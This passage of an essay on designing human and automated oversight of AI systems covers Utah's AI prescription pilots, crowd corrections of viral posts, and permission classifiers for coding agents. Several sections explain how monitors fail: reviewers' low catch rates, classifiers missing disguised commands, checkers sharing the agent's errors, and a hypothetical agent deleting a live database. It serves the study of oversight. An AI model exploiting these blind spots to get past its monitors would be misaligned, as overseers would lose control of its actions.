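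| Volume | If there are more actions than people can read carefully, they should review only the riskiest ones and a random sample of the rest. |
| Detectability of errors | If the output doesn't reveal the mistake, more reviewers won't help until designers show them something better. |
| Independence of judges | A crowd helps most if its members make different mistakes. If they all lack the same fact, a new source of information is worth more. |
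| Confidentiality | Private material limits review to employees or a small vetted group. |
| *Social* | |
| Whether people dispute the goal | If they agree on it, experts can measure success. If they don't, those affected need a say before release. |
| Who bears the harm | If it falls on outsiders, designers should consult them and set stricter limits than users would choose. |
| Who is accountable | One person can answer for a decision only if she had the information, time and power to make it. An anonymous crowd can't, so the organisation must. |
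| Whether skills survive | If people may have to take over, they need regular practice at the task. |
| What reviewers' work is like | Dull or distressing work calls for shorter shifts, fewer cases and a right to stop. |
| Whether those affected accept the result | An accurate decision may still need an explanation, an appeal or wider approval. |

A single answer may rule out an approach, so designers can't just add up the answers. For example, even an accurate crowd is too slow to stop a command that does permanent damage in nine seconds.

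Some considerations also conflict. For example, a rental company's customers would suffer if an agent deleted its database, but confidentiality prevents them from seeing it. The company can involve people at different stages. It could ask customers beforehand which losses would hurt them most, then leave individual approvals to its engineers.

### Joint optimisation

Joint optimisation means designing the technical and social parts of a system together, because optimising either part alone may make the whole worse. The idea comes from research on British coal mines. In 1951, Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth described how mechanisation had broken up small teams that used to do the whole job. Each shift now did one task, output was low and absenteeism was high. Trist later found that miners who used the same machinery but shared the tasks produced more coal and were absent less often.

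A similar problem can arise with a classifier that picks out commands for a person to review. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 weekly commands are harmful, and the reviewer becomes less careful as the number of prompts grows:

| Classifier setting | Prompts per week | Harmful commands among them | Reviewer's catch rate | Harmful commands stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 200 | 9 | 30% | 2.7 |
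| Selective | 20 | 7 | 70% | 4.9 |

An engineer who tested only the classifier would choose the sensitive setting, because it finds more harmful commands. But when the test includes the human reviewer, the selective setting stops nearly twice as many as the sensitive one. The catch rates here are invented, so a real company would have to measure its own reviewers' catch rates at both settings before choosing.

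The social part can also make up for faults in the technical part. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, suggests that users who don't understand an AI system's output should be able to ask a data analyst or an expert in the field. A hospital, for example, might benefit more from a staffed phone line than from another on-screen explanation. Herrmann also admits that sociotechnical design has concentrated on people who work inside a system and given too little attention to fairness for those outside it.

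Nesta, a British innovation foundation, gives two examples of how optimising only the technical part of a system can backfire. In Cochrane Crowd, volunteers categorise clinical reviews, and in Snapshot Wisconsin they identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Both projects trained classifiers on the volunteers' earlier work and used the classifiers for the simplest cases. The projects became more efficient, but evaluations found that the remaining work risked putting volunteers off by being too hard and too monotonous.

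Suppose 1,000 volunteers share 100,000 photographs, and a classifier takes over the easiest 60,000. Each volunteer's share falls from 100 to 40. If 700 of them lose interest and leave, the other 300 have about 133 each, all of them difficult. The project would also lose some of its wider benefits, which Nesta says include teaching the public about science. To help keep volunteers interested, a designer could leave some easy photographs in each person's queue, even though the classifier would sort them faster.

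### Can a number define "safe"?

A company can measure how many volunteers leave, but may not be able to measure whether a system is safe enough. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that safety criteria are often vague in a way that mathematics alone can't resolve. They compare the problem to the old puzzle of when a heap of sand stops being a heap if somebody removes one grain at a time.

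One answer is that an exact number exists but nobody knows it. Dobbe and colleagues see the same assumption in research that tries to learn people's preferences from their behaviour, because such research treats the right standard as something to discover. If so, better data would settle what counts as safe. They object that behaviour may be hard to observe, or that observing it would require surveillance.

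Their larger objection is that there may be nothing to discover yet, either because people have not agreed on a standard or because they hold values that no common scale can compare. Dobbe and colleagues borrow the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang for a decision between options that matter about equally but are too different for either to be better. For example, an AI prescriber might treat more people quickly, while a doctor would give fewer people a personal examination. A more accurate estimate of the error rate would not settle which is better.

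They want developers to look for such choices, give the people affected ways to object, and treat objections as reasons to revise the system's goals. They even say that deliberation should be the aim of AI safety, not just the way to achieve it. That seems too strong where people already agree on what they want to avoid, such as a plane crash.

There are also strong arguments for explicit numerical targets. A system needs definite instructions, and a driverless car can't act on a request to be considerate. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers who design autonomous machines to work with people inherited from fields such as aerospace the habit of proving safety mathematically. A car changing lanes might follow an assertive plan based on how other drivers usually react, but switch to a strict safety rule if one of them does something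 unexpected. Engineers can test such a rule before anyone gets hurt.

Targets also restrain the company. If it promises 95% accuracy in advance, it can't declare 88% a success afterwards, and outsiders can check the result. A promise to deliberate is much easier to keep in form only. Consultation can go on for years while the existing system harms people.

But somebody still has to choose what to measure. Andrus and colleagues point out that some mathematical definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once. For instance, if two groups repay loans at different rates, a useful scoring program can't give both groups the same approval rate and the same error rates. Even a lender that measures all of these precisely has to decide which matters most.

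The two positions can be combined, because people can set a precise threshold for a vague concept. A fixed voting age of 18 is clearer and fairer than testing each person's maturity, even though nobody becomes mature overnight. In the same way, the people affected by a system can help choose a numerical safety target without having to find the one true boundary of safety. Engineers can then test whether the system meets the target, and objections can lead to a new one.

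### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is using explicit targets to decide when an AI system needs less supervision. In a pilot that began in October 2026, an app from Nolla Health can give adults their first acne prescription without a visit to a doctor. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, which don't currently include oral medicines. The app doesn't treat severe acne.

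The company's description, reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), sets out three stages:

| Stage | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians separately approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | The AI issues prescriptions, and a physician reviews every case afterwards |
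| Later patients | A physician reviews a sample, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly checks of a sample in the third, but ABC News reports reviews "at least weekly" and then a 10% sample each month. The AI moves to the next stage only if it reaches 95% agreement with physicians, it causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves the move in writing.

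The design suits the task because acne is rarely urgent, so a physician has time to approve the early prescriptions. Patients can also stop using a cream, so a later review can still prevent most of the harm if it comes within days. The worst error would probably be to treat something as acne when it needed a doctor's attention, so reviewers should look for missed referrals as well as unsuitable creams.

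Meeting the targets would give less assurance than it seems to. If no serious adverse event occurs among 500 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or about 60 events among 10,000 later patients. The first stage is even less conclusive. If physicians would agree with only 93% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would still have about a 29% chance of reaching 95% agreement on its first 100 prescriptions.

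An agreement rate also depends on how readily physicians accept wrong prescriptions. They see the AI's prescription when they judge it, and the mammography experiment showed how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence an expert. If 10% of the prescriptions were wrong, and physicians accepted half of those and all of the correct ones, agreement would be 95%. ASCO AI in Oncology reports Nolla Health's claim that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but that figure has the same problem if the clinicians saw the recommendation first.

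An average could hide a small group of patients for whom the AI works badly. If physicians agreed with 99% of prescriptions for nine-tenths of patients and 60% for the rest, overall agreement would still be 95%. Under the target, prescribing a slightly stronger cream than necessary also counts as one disagreement, the same as missing a referral.

The Utah Department of Commerce set stricter figures for another pilot, by a company called Legion. The company needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 medication requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Its AI must hand the patient to a clinician at signs of suicidality or mania, so an error could be far more serious than with acne. A lower figure for acne is defensible, but somebody had to judge how much lower it should be.

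Such judgements have already drawn objections. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of an earlier pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). The board complained that nobody had consulted it and argued that each refill needs a clinician to check doses, side effects and other medicines (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state replied that physicians were reviewing every renewal in the first phase and that Doctronic had to show consistent safety before the rules loosened (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026).

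The reply addressed the risk but not the complaint about consultation. Nolla Health worked with the medical board before its launch, and practising physicians and dermatologists reviewed its design. Patients should also have a say, since they benefit from quicker treatment and are harmed by mistakes.

Utah has handled accountability well in one respect. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla Health is fully responsible for monitoring its system, and its terms of service can't exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm. This makes it harder for the company to shift blame to a reviewing physician. Utah also states in the agreement that it is not endorsing the technology.

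It can't settle every legal question. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review.

A sound design would keep Utah's three stages but change how physicians measure agreement. For some patients, a physician would choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, and the company would plant a few wrong prescriptions to measure how often physicians catch them. Physicians would grade disagreements by severity, and the state would look at results by skin tone. The state would also decide in advance which results would return the pilot to full approval.

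Sampling would continue after the 500th patient, with the results pooled over several months. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 of them are harmful. A 10% sample has about a 35% chance of containing none of the 10. Over three months, the chance of missing all 30 falls to about 4%, provided the reviewer recognises the harmful prescriptions in the sample.

### Corrections to viral posts

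A false post about a storm or an election can spread for hours before anyone corrects it. There are too many posts for a single editor to check, but the material is public and often easy to check, and a platform can remove a bad correction. These facts favour having AI draft corrections and a crowd judge them. Social considerations favour a crowd even more strongly, because people dispute what counts as misleading and many would not accept a verdict from the platform's owner or a government.

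Involving a crowd can be slow. On X, a decision on a Community Note typically takes about six hours. Nesta suggests that the balance between speed and participation should depend on the issue. Organisers of a debate on a contentious subject may accept a slow process to make it open and inclusive, while those responding to a humanitarian emergency or a disease outbreak may put speed ahead of involving more people.

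A platform could follow this advice by separating two kinds of correction. If a program finds that a photograph of "this morning's flood" appeared online six years ago, it could immediately add a provisional label with a link to the earlier page. Volunteers would then confirm or remove the label. A note about whether a flood policy failed would appear only after people who usually disagree found it helpful.

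Suppose the program adds 1,000 provisional labels, and 30 are wrong. For six hours, readers see 970 correct labels they would otherwise have missed, along with the 30 false ones. The labels do more good than harm unless a false label is more than about 32 times as harmful as a correct one is useful. A false label might be that harmful if it discredited a genuine evacuation warning, so the program should not label official warnings.

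Deciding which posts qualify for the fast procedure is contentious. A representative group could set the categories in advance, as the public did for Anthropic's experimental constitution. People whose posts get a label should also be able to appeal to someone other than the program's developers.

The platform would also have to monitor the effect on its volunteers. If the program handles all the old photographs, the volunteers will be left with the most bitter political arguments, much as those in Nesta's examples were left with the hardest cases. Raters are already scarce on X, so it may be worth giving them some easy notes even if a program could judge those notes without them.

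### A coding agent with access to a live database

Everyone agrees that a coding agent shouldn't delete customers' data, so a public vote would add little, and confidentiality rules out an anonymous crowd. The harm falls on customers who aren't present, and it may be permanent. A reviewer may also be unable to spot a mistake from the command alone, because the same text is harmless on a test database and disastrous on the live one.

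These answers suggest that design should come before supervision. The agent should work on a copy of the database, and its password should let it read the live database but not change it. Backups should be out of its reach. These limits take work to maintain. Anthropic makes the same point about sandboxes, which need new settings for each new capability. That work is reasonable for data that a company can't replace.

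A classifier can then check routine commands, such as running tests on the copy. The engineer approves the agent's plan, but a change to the live database also needs approval from the colleague who would have to restore the data if the change went wrong. That colleague's screen should show the database's name, the number of customers affected and the result of a trial run on the copy.

This gives the colleague time to review carefully. Suppose the agent runs 600 commands a week and only three would change the live database. In an hour, the colleague could spend 20 minutes on each of those three, but only six seconds on each command if they had to review all 600.

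Some engineers already work roughly in this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use Anthropic's classifier. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous deletion commands outright. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each action by hand when he works on live systems. An engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has set the classifier not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose to publish these success stories, so they show that the arrangement is practical but not that it is safer.

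### Should automated checks replace routine approvals?

One reason to replace routine approvals is that they seem to achieve little. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89%. People also did worse as prompts accumulated. Users reject plans far more often than commands, so reviewing plans may be a better use of their attention. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

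But people don't necessarily use the time they save to work on plans. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. He also left an agent working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. This may be an excellent use of his time, but it gives him more to review.

Designers have reason to keep people engaged, because people may otherwise lose the skill and awareness they need for the decisions that remain. Someone who never sees routine commands may not recognise an unusual one. Herrmann adds that people may value control for its own sake and accept some inefficiency to keep it. However, clicking "allow" hundreds of times builds little skill. Writing part of the code or investigating a sample of the agent's past commands would probably do more to maintain an engineer's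 skills.

Automated checks carry risk too, because the checker may make the same errors as the agent. Both may misread an ambiguous request or be misled by the same false statement planted in a file. Companies often buy both from the same developer, which makes shared errors more likely. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of Anthropic's classifier on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed considerably more than Anthropic had reported, partly because it did not check file edits.

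Replacing the classifier with people would not solve this by itself. Suppose an attacker sends the same disguised command to agents at 1,000 companies. If the classifier misses it once, it will probably miss it everywhere. Reviewers like Anthropic's testers would approve it at about 864 of the companies, but the other 136 would refuse, and one report from any of them could warn everybody else. This helps only if somebody collects the reports and the reviewers find the command suspicious.

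A company can reduce the errors a checker shares with the agent by giving the checker a different source of information. For example, a program that queries the database to find out whether it is live doesn't rely on the agent's classification of it as a test copy. A second classifier from another developer might also help, depending on how often the two classifiers miss the same commands. If each misses 11% of dangerous commands, about 1% would get past both when their errors are independent, and 11% when their errors are identical.

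A long experiment could settle much of the dispute. Researchers could randomly assign several hundred developers either to approve every command or to approve only plans and high-stakes commands, with a classifier handling the rest. For at least six months, they would plant errors in both groups' plans and high-stakes commands and count the harm that got through at every level. At the end, all the developers would diagnose a failure without AI.

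If the developers with fewer prompts caught more of the planted errors and were still as good at diagnosis, that would be strong evidence for saving people's attention. If they started well but fell behind after a few months, the case for keeping people engaged would be much stronger, and researchers could test whether regular practice helped them catch up. If both groups did equally badly, the company should stop relying on either kind of approval and restrict what the agent can do.

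To test for shared errors, researchers would collect dangerous actions that an agent had wrongly judged safe and show them to a classifier from the agent's developer, a classifier from another developer and experienced engineers. Each would also judge ordinary commands, to measure its false alarm rate. If the classifier from the agent's developer missed many more of the dangerous actions than the others did at a similar false alarm rate, companies would have good reason to buy the agent and the classifier from different developers. If all three missed the same actions, changing the reviewer would not be enough, and designers would have to give reviewers better information or remove the agent's permission to take those actions.
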